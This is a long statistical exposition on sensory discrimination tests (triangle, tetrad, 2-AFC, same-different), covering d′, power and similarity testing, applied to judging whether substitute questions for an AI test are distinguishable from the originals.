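The triangle and duo-trio tests respond very weakly to small differences. For small values of d′, the share of correct answers in both tests exceeds the chance rate by about

0.092 × d′².

A d′ of 0.5 therefore adds about two percentage points, and a d′ of 0.25 adds only about half a point. In the 2-AFC and 3-AFC tests the gain is roughly 0.28 × d′, so a d′ of 0.5 adds about 14 points.

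The square arises because the assessor doesn't know the direction of the difference. If B is slightly sweeter than A, it will stand out as the sweetest cup a little more often than if the milks were identical, and as the least sweet a little less often. In a triangle test the assessor is right in both cases, so the two changes almost cancel. They don't cancel in a 3-AFC test, because the assessor is right only when B stands out as the sweetest.

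It also means that a share near the chance rate is poor evidence that d′ is small. With 100 answers, luck can easily shift the share by five points. If d′ is about 0.7, the true rate in a triangle test is 38%, but the test could quite often produce 33 correct answers out of 100, which is what guessing would give on average. With the same d′, judges in a 2-AFC test who knew what to look for would answer correctly 69% of the time.

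Christensen gives an example in which assessors get 4 of 15 answers right in a 3-AFC test, slightly below the chance rate. The best estimate of d′ is zero, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) extends to a true rate of 55% correct, or a d′ of 0.72. The same result in a triangle test would give the same upper limit of 55%, but there that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. More answers narrow the range, and the number needed depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to rule out.

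Even a share of correct answers well above chance can make a difference seem smaller than it is. *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats* reports that close to half of the panellists in a triangle test could tell eggs laid by hens on two oat-based diets from ordinary ones. The researchers estimated d′ at 1.41 for one diet and 1.52 for the other. At those values, a 2-AFC test would produce around 85% correct answers if the difference lay in a quality that the panellists could name.

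### What d′ means for written items

*When eyes outvote ears* applies d′ to material much more complicated than milk. Participants tried to pick the winner of a music competition from sets of three performances, and the paper treats this as a 3-AFC test, allowing for differences in participants' ability. Winning performances differ from one another, as do the questions in an AI test, and in both cases these differences are an extra source of noise.

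Some of the noise comes from the judge, who may read the same question differently on different days, and much of the rest comes from variety among the questions. Suppose the average substitute is 2 points wordier than the average original on some scale, and the judge's own noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the questions within each set were equally wordy, d′ would be 2 and judges would get 60% of triangle tests right. If wordiness also varies within each set with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the total noise doubles to 2 points, so d′ falls to 1 and judges get 42% right, even though the average difference in wordiness is still 2 points. A d′ for test items therefore describes a gap relative to the variety within a particular set, and a low value may simply mean that the originals vary a lot.

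Written items also differ in many ways at once, such as topic, length, tone and number of steps, but the standard formulas assume a single quality. In *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a version of the model in which each sample is a point in a space of several dimensions. The assessor still picks the sample outside the closest pair in a triangle test, or the one closer to the reference in a duo-trio test. If the noise is the same for both kinds of sample, the share of correct answers in a duo-trio test depends only on the number of dimensions and the distance between their averages, measured in units of noise.

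Their formula gives 58% correct for a distance of 1 in a duo-trio test with one dimension, 57% with two and 53% with ten. The extra dimensions add random differences to every comparison, which make the real difference between the sets harder to detect. If judges compare questions on ten qualities and only one of them separates the sets, the result could be near chance even when the distance would be fairly noticeable on its own. An evaluator who applied the one-dimensional formula to 53% would get a d′ of about 0.6 instead of 1.

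That calculation also assumes that judges weigh each quality sensibly. Greengard and colleagues explain that straight-line distance may be the wrong measure, because people can be more sensitive to some changes than to others, and their sensitivity may depend on the starting point. Vision scientists can map these sensitivities for colours by running thousands of trials, but nobody has an equivalent map for exam questions. Two judges may not attend to the same qualities.

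Judges may also use a different rule. *Some Memories are Odder than Others*, by O'Connor, Guhl and colleagues, describes one for people who know roughly where both kinds of item lie on the scale. Such a person decides which kind the middle item belongs to, then picks the highest item if it belongs to the lower kind, or the lowest item if it belongs to the higher kind. *Optimal decision rules for the oddity task* (Versfeld, Dai and Green, 1994) shows that the best rule depends on how strongly the impressions within a set are correlated. A judge who has learned what substitutes look like could use this alternative and get more answers right than someone who only compares distances. The triangle formula would then overestimate d′.

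O'Connor and colleagues found that neither rule worked for memory. Their participants saw sets of three items and picked the odd one out, which was either the only new item or the only one they had studied earlier. The standard one-dimensional model of memory assumes that studied items vary more than new ones in how familiar they feel, which should make a new item harder to find among two studied ones than a studied item among two new ones. In four experiments, the new item was easier to find. The researchers suggest that people recalled details of having seen the studied items as well as sensing how familiar they felt. Similarly, judges who have seen a well-known AI test before may recognise two of its questions and correctly pick the third as the odd one out without comparing their style.

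A good fit to the data doesn't show that the model is right, either. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) proves that a sufficiently flexible Thurstonian model can reproduce any pattern of same-different answers. The model makes testable predictions only because of its added assumptions, such as bell curves of equal width, and varied test items are most likely to break those very assumptions. For instance, substitutes written by one person may resemble each other more than the originals do. Sets with two substitutes would then be easier than sets with two originals, and a single d′ would describe neither kind of set.

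Some failures show up in the share of correct answers but not in d′. If judges are right in only 25% of triangle tests, Christensen's software gives a d′ of zero, the same as for pure guessing, because the model doesn't allow for a true rate below chance. With enough answers, though, 25% suggests that judges are consistently picking the wrong item, as they would if a substitute were a close rewrite of one of the originals. An evaluator should therefore report the share of correct answers alongside d′, separately for sets with two originals and sets with two substitutes.

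## Statistical power, and why finding no difference does not show similarity

An evaluator can avoid finding a difference between substitutes and originals by using very few judges. Two judges who each guess at one triangle will both be right one time in nine (11%), so even a perfect score from two judges isn't significant at the 5% level. Any set of substitutes would therefore pass, even one written in a different language from the originals. The table of critical counts in FAO's *Triangle Test for Difference* starts at three assessors, all of whom must be correct.

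A test like this has no power. Power is the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference, the number of answers, the significance level and the type of test.

### The power of a difference test

Christensen works through a duo-trio test with 20 trials, where a trial is one set of samples judged once. Someone guessing would get 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right 2.1% of the time, so the critical value at the 5% level (the smallest significant number of correct answers) is 15.

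Now suppose that half the assessors are discriminators (p_d = 0.5), which is a large difference. On average, the assessors will give 15 correct answers out of 20 (75%). But the count varies between experiments and reaches 15 only 62% of the time. The power is therefore 0.62, and the experimenter would miss this large difference 38% of the time.

Smaller differences require far more trials. If d′ is 0.9, assessors will be right in about 40% of triangle tests. A panel of 30, which needs 15 correct answers, would detect that difference only 18% of the time. Christensen calculates that 80% power, a common target, requires 297 trials.

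Adding a few trials can reduce the power. With 300 trials instead of 297, it drops to 77%, though the risk of a false alarm also falls, from about 5% to 4%. The number of correct answers has to be a whole number, so the critical value rises in steps, and it is 113 for 297 trials and 115 for 300. The three extra trials produce only 1.2 more correct answers on average, but the panel needs two more. As the experimenter adds trials, the power climbs until the critical value next goes up, then drops and climbs again. From 318 trials onwards it never drops below 80%, so 318 is the safe number to plan for if the final turnout is uncertain.

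### How the tests compare

Bi and Kuesten (2024), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, calculate the variance of the d′ estimate from each type of test. This variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials. With 100 trials and a d′ of about 1, it is 0.114 for the duo-trio test, 0.099 for the triangle test and 0.033 for the tetrad test. So 33 tetrads measure d′ as precisely as 100 triangles or 116 duo-trios. The sensory statisticians John Ennis and Virginie Jesionka also found that the tetrad test can need only a third of the triangle test's sample.

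The same-different test does worst in this comparison. With 100 matched and 100 unmatched pairs, the variance is 0.272, so an experimenter would need about 550 pairs to match the precision of 100 triangle tests. This is partly because the assessors in this example were very strict, calling only 27% of the matched pairs "same". If they had called 60% of them "same", 240 pairs would have been enough.

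These theoretical figures assume that people are equally sensitive in every test, but a fourth sample could tire tasters or make it harder for them to remember the first. *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* looked for this effect and estimated how much smaller the difference seemed in the tetrad test. The tetrad test was still more powerful than the triangle test.

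*Beverage Complexity Yields Unpredicted Power Results for Seven Discrimination Test Methods* (Bloom, Baik and Lee, 2019) compared the methods using 61 panellists and six pairs of commercial-type drinks, including teas, tomato juices and sodas. In theory, the most powerful method should have been a form of 2-AFC in which the panellists themselves put the difference into words. It was the least powerful, and triangle tests did best overall. The researchers suspect that the drinks were too complex, since the samples differed in several ways at once. Test questions also differ in several ways at once, so an evaluator should be wary of relying on a 2-AFC test unless the likely difference is already known.

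For short questions, the tetrad test is probably the best choice when nobody knows what the difference might be. Its advantage is less certain for long safety scenarios, because a judge would have to keep four of them in mind.

### Passing for lack of data

Sensory scientists once commonly tested for similarity with an ordinary difference test. They chose a margin, recruited enough assessors to detect a difference of that size, and declared the products similar if the result wasn't significant. John Castura of the sensory software company Compusense calls this the power approach. He simulated it in *Equivalence Tests and Non-inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications* (2018) for a triangle test with a margin of 30% discriminators and the recommended 66 assessors.

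With that number of assessors, the approach did protect against large differences, since products with 30% discriminators passed as similar only 5% of the time. Products with 10% discriminators, well inside the margin, passed 71% of the time. But when Castura increased the panel to 660, they passed only 2.5% of the time. In the duo-trio simulations in *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing* (2010), the pass rate also fell, from 63% with 96 assessors to 3% with 960.

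The products were just as similar in the larger experiments. The difference test compares the result with guessing, not with the margin, so a large enough panel will detect even a trivial difference. With ten times as much data, a company would almost certainly reject a recipe it had been willing to accept.

A panel that is too small has the opposite effect. In another of Castura's examples, the plan calls for 25 assessors and a significance level of 10%. If all 25 attend and 12 answer correctly, the difference is significant. If only 22 attend and 10 answer correctly, it isn't, and the company declares the products similar, even though the share of correct answers is almost the same (45% instead of 48%). An evaluator whose money runs out before all the judges are recruited is therefore more likely to declare the substitutes indistinguishable.

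*Equivalence and non-inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* (2023) calls this way of inferring similarity "heavily flawed" and urges sensory scientists to abandon it. Standards have also been moving away from it. ASTM International's 2015 tetrad standard used one table of critical values to test for both difference and similarity. The 2023 revision has a separate table for similarity and warns that researchers can't conclude that samples are similar from failing to find a significant difference.

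### The similarity test

A similarity test reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the experimenter needs evidence against it. *Similarity testing in sensory and consumer research* (2005) traces the idea to work on bioequivalence, where a drug company must show that a new version of a medicine acts in the body much as the old one does.

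Christensen's example is a duo-trio test with 100 trials and a margin of p_d = 1/3. If a third of the assessors are discriminators, the expected share of correct answers is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or two-thirds. With that share, the chance of 58 or fewer correct answers is 4.2%, and the chance of 59 or fewer is 6.4%. At the 5% level, the products therefore count as similar if the assessors give at most 58 correct answers.

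If the products are indistinguishable, they will pass 96% of the time. If p_d is 0.2, which is still inside the margin, they will pass only 38% of the time, a power Christensen calls "horrible". An evaluator whose substitutes are good but imperfect needs either a wider margin or many more trials.

The two kinds of error also change places. The significance level now limits the risk of accepting substitutes that differ by as much as the margin, which is the mistake that matters most to someone replacing a test. Low power now means rejecting good substitutes, so an evaluator can no longer pass by collecting too little data. For example, with five duo-trio trials and the same margin, substitutes pass only if judges give at most one correct answer, and judges who were purely guessing would do that less than one time in five.

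Castura's simulated triangle tests show how the two approaches differ. With 66 assessors and a margin of 30% discriminators, the power approach and the similarity test happen to set the same limit, and products pass with up to 28 correct answers. With 660 assessors, the power approach allows 240 correct answers (36%), while the similarity test allows 330 (50%). If 10% of assessors were discriminators, about 264 answers would be correct, so the products would fail under the power approach but pass the similarity test.

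A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion and also shows whether judges can tell the sets apart. Substitutes pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for p_d lies below the margin. Suppose judges answer 250 out of 600 triangles correctly. The interval runs from roughly 7% to 18% discriminators. It excludes zero, so judges can tell the sets apart, but it also lies below a margin of 20%, so the sets are similar enough to pass. A difference test cannot show that two sets are both different and similar enough.

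In a 2-AFC test, a difference can push the share of answers picking the substitute below one half as well as above it. If judges are asked which of two questions is wordier and pick the substitute only 35% of the time, the substitutes are too terse. To show similarity, the evaluator therefore needs to set a limit on each side of one half and show that the true share lies between them, which takes two one-sided tests. Castura gives the example of a saltiness test with limits of 42% and 58%. The experimenter would need about 330 answers to have 80% power when there is no difference.

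### How many answers a certificate takes

An evaluator can estimate the number of trials in advance with the normal approximation, which replaces the exact distribution of correct answers with a bell curve. If p₀ is the share of correct answers at the margin and p_A is the share the evaluator really expects, then for 80% power at the 5% level

n = [(0.84 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₀ − p_A)]².

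For a triangle test with a margin of p_d = 0.1, p₀ is 0.4. If the evaluator expects judges to guess, p_A is 1/3, and the formula gives about 325 trials. The evaluator can conclude similarity within this margin only if judges give at most 115 correct answers, and guessing alone would produce 108 on average.

Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number of trials needed to about 1,270, roughly four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the distance between p₀ and p_A.

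| Margin (p_d) | Equivalent d′ in a triangle test | Correct answers at the margin | Trials if there is no difference | Trials if the true p_d is half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.64 | 53% | 38 | 155 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 47% | 84 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 40% | 325 | 1,320 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 37% | 1,270 | 5,130 |

The last column is the more realistic guide for test items, since two sets of questions by different authors will rarely be exactly alike.

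Panels in food research are usually much smaller. Suffys, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha*, tested two fermented buckwheat drinks on 60 people and set a limit of 20% discriminators. Their tasters could tell the drinks apart. But a similarity test with that limit would have allowed at most 21 correct answers, so even identical drinks would have passed only about two-thirds of the time.

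Giving each judge many triangle tests might save money. ISO permits this in a test for a difference but not in a test for similarity, because the null hypotheses differ. In a difference test, the null hypothesis is that nobody can tell the samples apart. Everyone is then guessing, so it doesn't matter whether 300 guesses come from 300 people or ten. In a similarity test, the null hypothesis is that some people can tell the samples apart, and a small panel may not include any of them.

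Suppose one person in ten always spots the substitute and everyone else guesses. The true p_d is 0.1, so substitutes should fail a test with that margin 95% of the time. They will if 325 different people judge one triangle each. But if 13 people judge 25 triangles each, there is a 25% chance that none of them can spot the substitutes. Overall, the substitutes would pass about a quarter of the time, five times the 5% set by the significance level.

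*Equivalence and non-inferiority tests using replicated discrimination and preference data* provides a test that allows for such differences between assessors. The test loses only a moderate amount of power as long as each assessor doesn't repeat the task too often. Reusing the same questions causes the same problem as reusing the same judges. If 325 people all judge triangles made from the same five substitutes, the result provides little evidence about the other substitutes in the set.

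### Where the margin comes from

The margin determines what a pass means. In a worked example, Bi and Kuesten use a limit of d′ = 3 and find that a product with an estimated d′ of 2.49 is significantly "similar" to the control. In a 2-AFC test, people would tell the two products apart about 96% of the time. The calculation is correct, but few companies would want to act on it. Anyone who reports that substitutes passed a similarity test should therefore choose the margin before seeing the answers and include it in the report.

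Statistics can't supply the margin. Castura writes that researchers have to set it according to what matters in practice, perhaps with the help of historical data. ASTM International mentions the product's importance to the company and its stage of development as factors. A firm might tolerate a bigger change in an early prototype than in its best-selling drink. The margin can also be wider in one direction than the other. In another of Castura's examples, people expect some bitterness in a product but dislike too much, so the company accepts a 6-point drop in bitterness on the panel's scale but only a 3-point rise.

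Ideally the margin would be based on consumers' judgments. In *Establishing the consumer relevance of a sensory difference using the same-different method* (2018), Castura describes a 2013 proposal by Rousseau and Ennis for doing this with a same-different test. The Thurstonian model for that test estimates both d′ and τ (tau), the gap people require before they say "different". A company could use τ as its margin, on the reasoning that consumers won't remark on a smaller difference.

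Castura, King and Findlay (2019), in *Does the τ estimate from same-different test data represent a relevant sensory...*, tried this with polyurethane foams. They had 292 untrained people each complete six same-different tests and six tetrad tests, pressing the foams by hand. The estimates of τ were much larger than is usual for food and drink. The same-different tests also gave larger values of d′ than the tetrad tests for the same foams. The researchers advised against using τ from a same-different test to judge a d′ from the same data, and even more strongly against using it to judge a d′ from a tetrad test.

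Sensory scientists also disagree about which unit to use for the similarity limit. The same limit on p_d corresponds to a different d′ in each test. Jesionka, Rousseau and Ennis (2014), in *Transitioning from proportion of discriminators to a more meaningful measure of sensory difference*, argue that p_d's limitations can lead to serious mistakes and that researchers should stop using it. They accept that d′ is harder to explain to managers and provide tables to help with this. Bi (2011) had already worked out critical values and sample sizes for limits set in d′, in *Similarity Tests Using Forced-Choice Methods in Terms of Thurstonian Discriminal Distance, d′*. Others combine the two measures, as Worch and Delcher (2013) do in *A Practical Guideline for Discrimination Testing Combining both the Proportion of Discriminators and Thurstonian Approaches*. In 2021, ISO added guidance on the Thurstonian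 model to its triangle test standard, alongside the older guessing model.

The choice between setting the margin in d′ and setting it as a proportion of discriminators (p_d) can change the size of the experiment considerably. ASTM International's tetrad standard classes a margin as small if it is below a d′ of 0.5 or below 20% discriminators. In a tetrad test, 20% discriminators corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, which is near the top of the standard's medium range. To rule out anything more than a small difference, an evaluator would need about 85 tetrads if the limit is 20% discriminators and roughly 700 if it is a d′ of 0.5.

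The case for d′ is stronger because it is at least meant to measure the same thing in every test. The foam results show that it doesn't always do so, so an evaluator should also name the test used and give the share of correct answers that the margin implies. Setting the margin in d′ also shows how many more trials an undirected question needs. To rule out a d′ of 0.5 when there is no difference, an evaluator needs about 2,800 triangle trials but only about 80 trials with 2-AFC. However, the 2-AFC result rules out a difference only in the quality that the judges were told to look for.

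For test items, the harder problem is that neither unit has a natural limit to use as the margin. A soda company can set its margin by what drinkers notice or mind, but an evaluator cares about models' scores, and a given d′ doesn't correspond to a fixed change in scores. An extra step in one question out of ten could lower scores and still be much harder to notice than a harmless spelling quirk.

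If several people wrote the original test, the evaluator can set the margin by measuring how well judges distinguish one author's questions from another's. The substitutes must then differ from the originals by no more than that, because the test's users have already accepted that much variety. Comparing random halves of the originals wouldn't work, because their d′ should be zero and a similarity test needs a margin above zero.

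## How assessors and test designs bias the result

An assessor's answer in a difference or similarity test depends partly on what they count as a difference, and on how well they remember the first sample by the time they reach the last. The calculations for these tests don't account for this and treat each answer as a measurement of how alike the samples are. Most such influences hide real differences, which makes a similarity test easier to pass. An evaluator with tired or careless assessors is therefore more likely to approve a poor set of substitutes.

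### How big a difference has to be

In the same-different test, the τ-criterion is how different two samples must seem before an assessor says "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony compare it to a yardstick whose length varies from person to person and, for the same person, over time.

Suppose that substitutes differ from originals by a d′ of 2 and that two judges are equally good at perceiving this. The liberal judge says "different" whenever two questions seem more than 1 unit of noise apart, while the cautious judge requires 3 units. Under the Thurstonian model, the probability of saying "different" is

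2 − 2Φ(τ/√2) for matched pairs, and

Φ((d′ − τ)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2) for unmatched pairs.

| Judge | "Different" for matched pairs | "Different" for unmatched pairs | Correct overall | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (τ = 1) | 48% | 78% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Cautious (τ = 3) | 3% | 24% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Both pooled | 26% | 51% | 63% | 1.6 |

Solving the two equations separately for each judge gives both a d′ of 2, although the liberal judge seems three times as good at spotting substitutes when only the unmatched pairs are considered.

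The correction fails if the evaluator first pools the answers, because the formulas assume a single τ. The pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.6, so the sets look more alike than they do to either judge. Olivas, LopezMalo and colleagues (2014), in *The Same‐Different Method*, found an extreme case when they tested mango juices in an ordinary dining area. Triangle and duo-trio tests gave low values of d′, but the same-different test gave zero. The researchers attribute the zero to variation in τ, which made the overall limit so large that wrong answers outnumbered right ones when the juices differed.

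Assessors who are less sensitive may also be more biased in their answers. *Influence of sensitivity on response bias in taste and audition* reports that tasters with poorer sensitivity seem to have adopted more extreme response criteria than better tasters. In the same work, three people compared tones of different loudness and mostly answered "same".

The problem is probably worse with test questions, because no two are the same and each judge has to set their own limit. An evaluator who uses this test should collect enough pairs from each judge to estimate that judge's τ, and give judges practice pairs that show how much originals normally differ.

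### Hits, false alarms and ROC curves

The "A"–"not A" test involves another limit, the β-criterion. After reading a batch of originals, a judge forms an impression of how stilted each new question is and calls it a substitute if it seems more stilted than this limit. A judge who expects most of the questions to be substitutes will set the limit lower.

Wichchukit and O'Mahony give the example of a taster looking for rancid food, who reports rancidity in 68% of the rancid samples (hits) and 30% of the fresh ones (false alarms). If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p below it, then

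d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = 0.47 − (−0.52) = 0.99.

If the same taster became stricter, the two rates might fall to 31% and 7%. The taster would then miss most of the rancid samples, but d′ would still be about 1.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible position of the line. The diagonal, where the two rates are equal, is the curve for a taster who can't tell the samples apart. The more sensitive a taster is, the further their curve lies from the diagonal. For example, 80% hits with 30% false alarms lies on the curve for a d′ of about 1.4. A taster who becomes stricter or more lenient moves along the same curve.

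To avoid running a separate experiment for each level of strictness, experimenters ask assessors to add to each answer whether they are sure, fairly sure or guessing, which gives six possible responses. Counting only "substitute, sure" as a yes produces the strictest point on the curve, adding "substitute, fairly sure" produces the next, and so on.

The area under the curve equals the share of correct answers expected from the same person in a 2-AFC test. An evaluator can calculate this area without assuming bell curves of equal width, though a d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of 76% only under that assumption. The shape of the curve shows whether the assumption is reasonable, because the curve will be lopsided if the substitutes vary less than the originals.

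The area has another meaning in the same-different test. *An area theorem for the same-different experiment* (1999) proves that, when people answer according to the size of the gap, the area under their curve equals the best share of correct answers that an unbiased person could get by judging each sample separately. For the liberal and cautious judges described earlier, the area is 73%, well above the 65% and 60% they got right.

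### Comparing or classifying

In the same-different test, assessors can either compare the samples and apply a τ-criterion, or classify each sample separately with a β-criterion and answer "same" if both fall in the same class.

Assessors tasting food usually compare the samples with each other instead of classifying each one. Wichchukit and O'Mahony review experiments with orange drinks, raspberry drinks and milk in which the ROC curves fitted the comparing strategy (the τ-criterion) better. Practice doesn't seem to change this, since four people who each did over 2,000 tests with water and very weak salt solutions all kept comparing. In another experiment, two of four people switched to classifying when they had to say whether each sample was salt or water before judging the pair.

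People also seem to have classified the samples when these were word meanings or kanji (Japanese characters). Judges of written test questions could easily do the same, calling two questions different because one looks like a substitute and the other doesn't.

The estimate of d′ depends on how assessors are assumed to reach their answers. In an exercise from the Technical University of Denmark, assessors answer "same" for 57 of 100 matched pairs and "different" for 58 of 100 unmatched pairs. If they were comparing the two samples in each pair, d′ is 1.23. If they were classifying each sample as one product or the other, with the dividing line midway between the products, the same counts imply a d′ of about 1.0. The first figure is contrasted in the exercise with 0.37, the value from an "A"–"not A" analysis.

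Graded answers can in principle show which of the two methods people used, because the methods produce curves of different shapes. But the shapes are easiest to distinguish when d′ is between about 1.8 and 2.5. Good substitutes should have a much lower d′, so an evaluator will often have to report the result under each method.

### Why forced choice resists response bias

In a triangle or 2-AFC test, the assessor doesn't have to decide how large a difference must be to count. However small the differences seem, the assessor must choose the sample most different from the others in a triangle test, or the stronger of the two in a 2-AFC test.

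Assessors may still favour a position. If the odd question is first in a third of the sets, an assessor who always picks the first question will be right a third of the time, so the habit does not change the chance rate. It does make real differences harder to detect. With a d′ of 1, an assessor who picks the first question without comparing the three in one triangle out of five will get about 40% right instead of 42%.

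*Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice* (Ennis and O'Mahony, 1995) extended the models for triangle and 3-AFC tests to allow for favoured positions and for the effect of one sample on the next. The extended models were applied to four people tasting distilled water and weak salt solutions. A simpler precaution is to count how often each judge picks each position, which is also worth doing with language model judges.

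### Memory, order and fatigue

Each extra sample gives the assessor more to remember. In *Memory Load Influences Taste Sensitivities*, 26 people tasted sugar and a bitter substance while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. They detected each taste less often when the memory task was harder.

This may explain why the same-different test sometimes does better than statistical theory predicts. In 1998 Rousseau, Meyer and O'Mahony compared the methods using vanilla yogurts. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report that the version in which each assessor judges one matched and one unmatched pair was more powerful than the triangle and duo-trio tests. Variation in τ can cancel this advantage, as the mango juice result shows.

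The tetrad test's fourth sample can make assessors less sensitive to differences. *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children* found that the tetrad test still kept its advantage over the triangle test. Under the Thurstonian model, people with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 get 42% of triangles right, while a d′ of only 0.7 is enough to get 42% of tetrads right. The fourth sample could therefore reduce d′ by about 30% before the triangle test became the better choice.

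A test with more samples can still be more sensitive, however. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) found that a tetrad test in which assessors know which quality to look for was significantly more sensitive than 2-AFC, even though theory gives it only a slight advantage and the extra samples should have made it worse.

In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates*, Hautus, van Hout and colleagues (2022) gave seven people water flavoured with orange essence and found no significant difference in average d′ between the triangle test, the tetrad test and a 2-AFC test with a reminder. Seven people are too few to show that the averages are equal. More usefully, for the hardest comparisons, d′ varied less in the 2-AFC test with a reminder than in the other two.

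The order in which people taste samples also matters. Lee and O'Mahony (2007), in *Difference test sensitivity*, measured a higher d′ in 3-AFC tests with water and weak salt solutions when the mouth rinse differed from both samples. In a paper with the same main title, Lee and Kim (2008) compared versions of the duo-trio test. Assessors did best when they tasted the reference at the start and again at the end. When they tasted it only at the start, the result depended on which solution was the odd one, probably because the tongue adapts to salt.

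Judges reading test items don't need to rinse between samples as tasters do, and an evaluator can leave three short questions on the screen for as long as a judge likes. Memory does matter with long safety scenarios, so it is safer to present two at a time than three, and the evaluator should encourage judges to scroll back.

Earlier items can still influence how a reader judges later ones. After their 2,000 same-different tests, the four tasters mentioned above moved on to an "A"–"not A" test. All four said they at first compared each sample with the previous one instead of with the standard, although the data confirmed this for only one. A judge who reads forty questions in a row could easily do the same. Keeping a page of originals in view should help, as should giving each judge a different random order.

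But a reminder can also change the task. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment with two margarines in which an ordinary 2-AFC test gave a d′ of 1.31. When assessors tasted one of the margarines as a reminder before each pair, d′ fell to 0.81. The extra sample may have burdened their memory, or they may have stopped comparing the pair and looked for the sample that matched the reminder, as in a duo-trio test. The duo-trio formula gives a d′ of 1.81 for the same answers, which seems too high, so perhaps only some assessors did this. If judges see a page of originals next to each pair of questions, the evaluator should tell them whether to match the questions to the page or compare the two questions with each other.

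### Many answers from a few assessors

Good judges are expensive, so an evaluator may want each one to do many tests. However, repeated answers from the same judges give less information than the same number of answers from different people, because some judges are better than others. In *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests*, people's performance in triangle tests correlated with their performance in repeated paired comparisons, so the differences between people were not just luck.

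Statisticians disagree about whether the ordinary binomial test is valid when assessors' repeated answers are pooled. Lee and O'Mahony (2006), in *Sensory Difference Testing*, warn that it can produce many false alarms. Kunert and Meyners (1999), in *On the Triangle Test with Replications*, reply to earlier versions of this argument. They accept that assessors differ in ability when the products differ, but point out that ability does not help when the products are identical, so the test stays valid if the experimenter has randomised the samples properly.

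Kunert and Meyners have the better argument. If a few gifted judges produce a significant result, they have detected a real difference. But the pooled analysis miscalculates the precision of the estimate for people in general.

The beta-binomial model allows for unequal ability. Each assessor has their own probability of a correct answer, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. An index, γ (gamma), describes how widely they are spread, from 0 if everyone is alike to 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. If assessors give N answers in total, k each, and the average probability is p, the variance of the number of correct answers is

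N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)γ].

This is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by the last factor, so N answers from people who each give k answers provide as much information about the average as N / [1 + (k − 1)γ] answers from different people.

Schlich, Dacremont and Brockhoff (2000) estimated how much repeated tests by the same person are worth in *Application of replicated difference testing*. In six experiments with non-alcoholic drinks, groups of 12 to 61 students repeated triangle tests between 8 and 60 times. On average, ten tests by one person were worth about as much as single tests by five people. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.11 in the formula above. With that γ, even thousands of tests by one person would be worth no more than single tests by about nine people.

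The value of γ depends on who is on the panel. Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony (2007), in *Sensory difference tests*, had a less sensitive and a more sensitive group do 2-AFC and 3-AFC tests. γ was zero within each group but became significant when the researchers combined the groups. They then gave the less sensitive group a warm-up before another round of 2-AFC tests. Its sensitivity rose, and combining the groups no longer made γ significant.

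Unequal ability among assessors is a bigger problem in a similarity test. Christensen notes that the ordinary binomial test may then be too liberal, meaning products pass more often than the significance level allows.

In the earlier example, 13 judges answered 25 triangles each. When one person in ten always spotted the substitutes and everyone else guessed, substitutes at the margin passed about a quarter of the time instead of 5%. With a milder spread of ability (a γ of 0.05), they pass about 13% of the time. With the same spread but 65 judges giving five answers each, they pass about 7% of the time. The best remedy is therefore to recruit more judges and give each one fewer trials.

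If that is impossible, the evaluator can estimate the spread among assessors and allow for it. *Analyzing data using the chance-corrected beta-binomial model* (2019) gives confidence intervals for both the average and the spread, using a version of the model in which nobody's true rate falls below chance. Linander develops Thurstonian models that treat individual assessors as a source of variation and can show how they differ. Both approaches need repeated answers from each person, and Schlich and colleagues thought at least ten were necessary to estimate the spread properly.

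### Choosing and preparing the panel

A company that wants to know whether ordinary customers will notice a change needs to test it on ordinary customers. Skilled assessors provide a stricter test, because if they can't find a difference, other people probably can't either. An evaluator checking substitute test items usually wants the stricter test.

Screening can remove people who can't do the task, but a single trial is a weak screen. *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan* required each of 28 participants to pass one triangle test for their apple ratings to count, and excluded the one person who failed. Someone guessing had a one in three chance of passing. Requiring three correct answers out of three would reduce that to one in 27, but it would also exclude some capable people who made a mistake.

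The screening trials must be separate from the real ones, because discarding judges who do badly on the real triangle tests would exaggerate the difference. Discarding the most successful judges as "suspicious" would understate it.

What assessors do before a test also affects their sensitivity. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a test in which experienced panellists had to recognise one margarine among six. They did better after tasting all six than after tasting only the target, perhaps because they learned from the other five where the target's range ended. In another experiment, consumers who had first rated milks for liking, freshness and the like were better at telling similar milks apart than those who had first rated how similar milks were to a reference.

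Judges of test items would probably also do better after seeing labelled examples of both originals and substitutes. Telling them after each trial whether they were right would have a similar effect, since they could gradually learn what gives substitutes away. With either kind of help, the test measures whether a reader can learn to find substitutes, rather than whether substitutes stand out to a fresh reader. This makes the test harder for substitutes to pass, but judges may learn to spot a harmless difference, such as a preference for round numbers, so the evaluator should ask them what they noticed.

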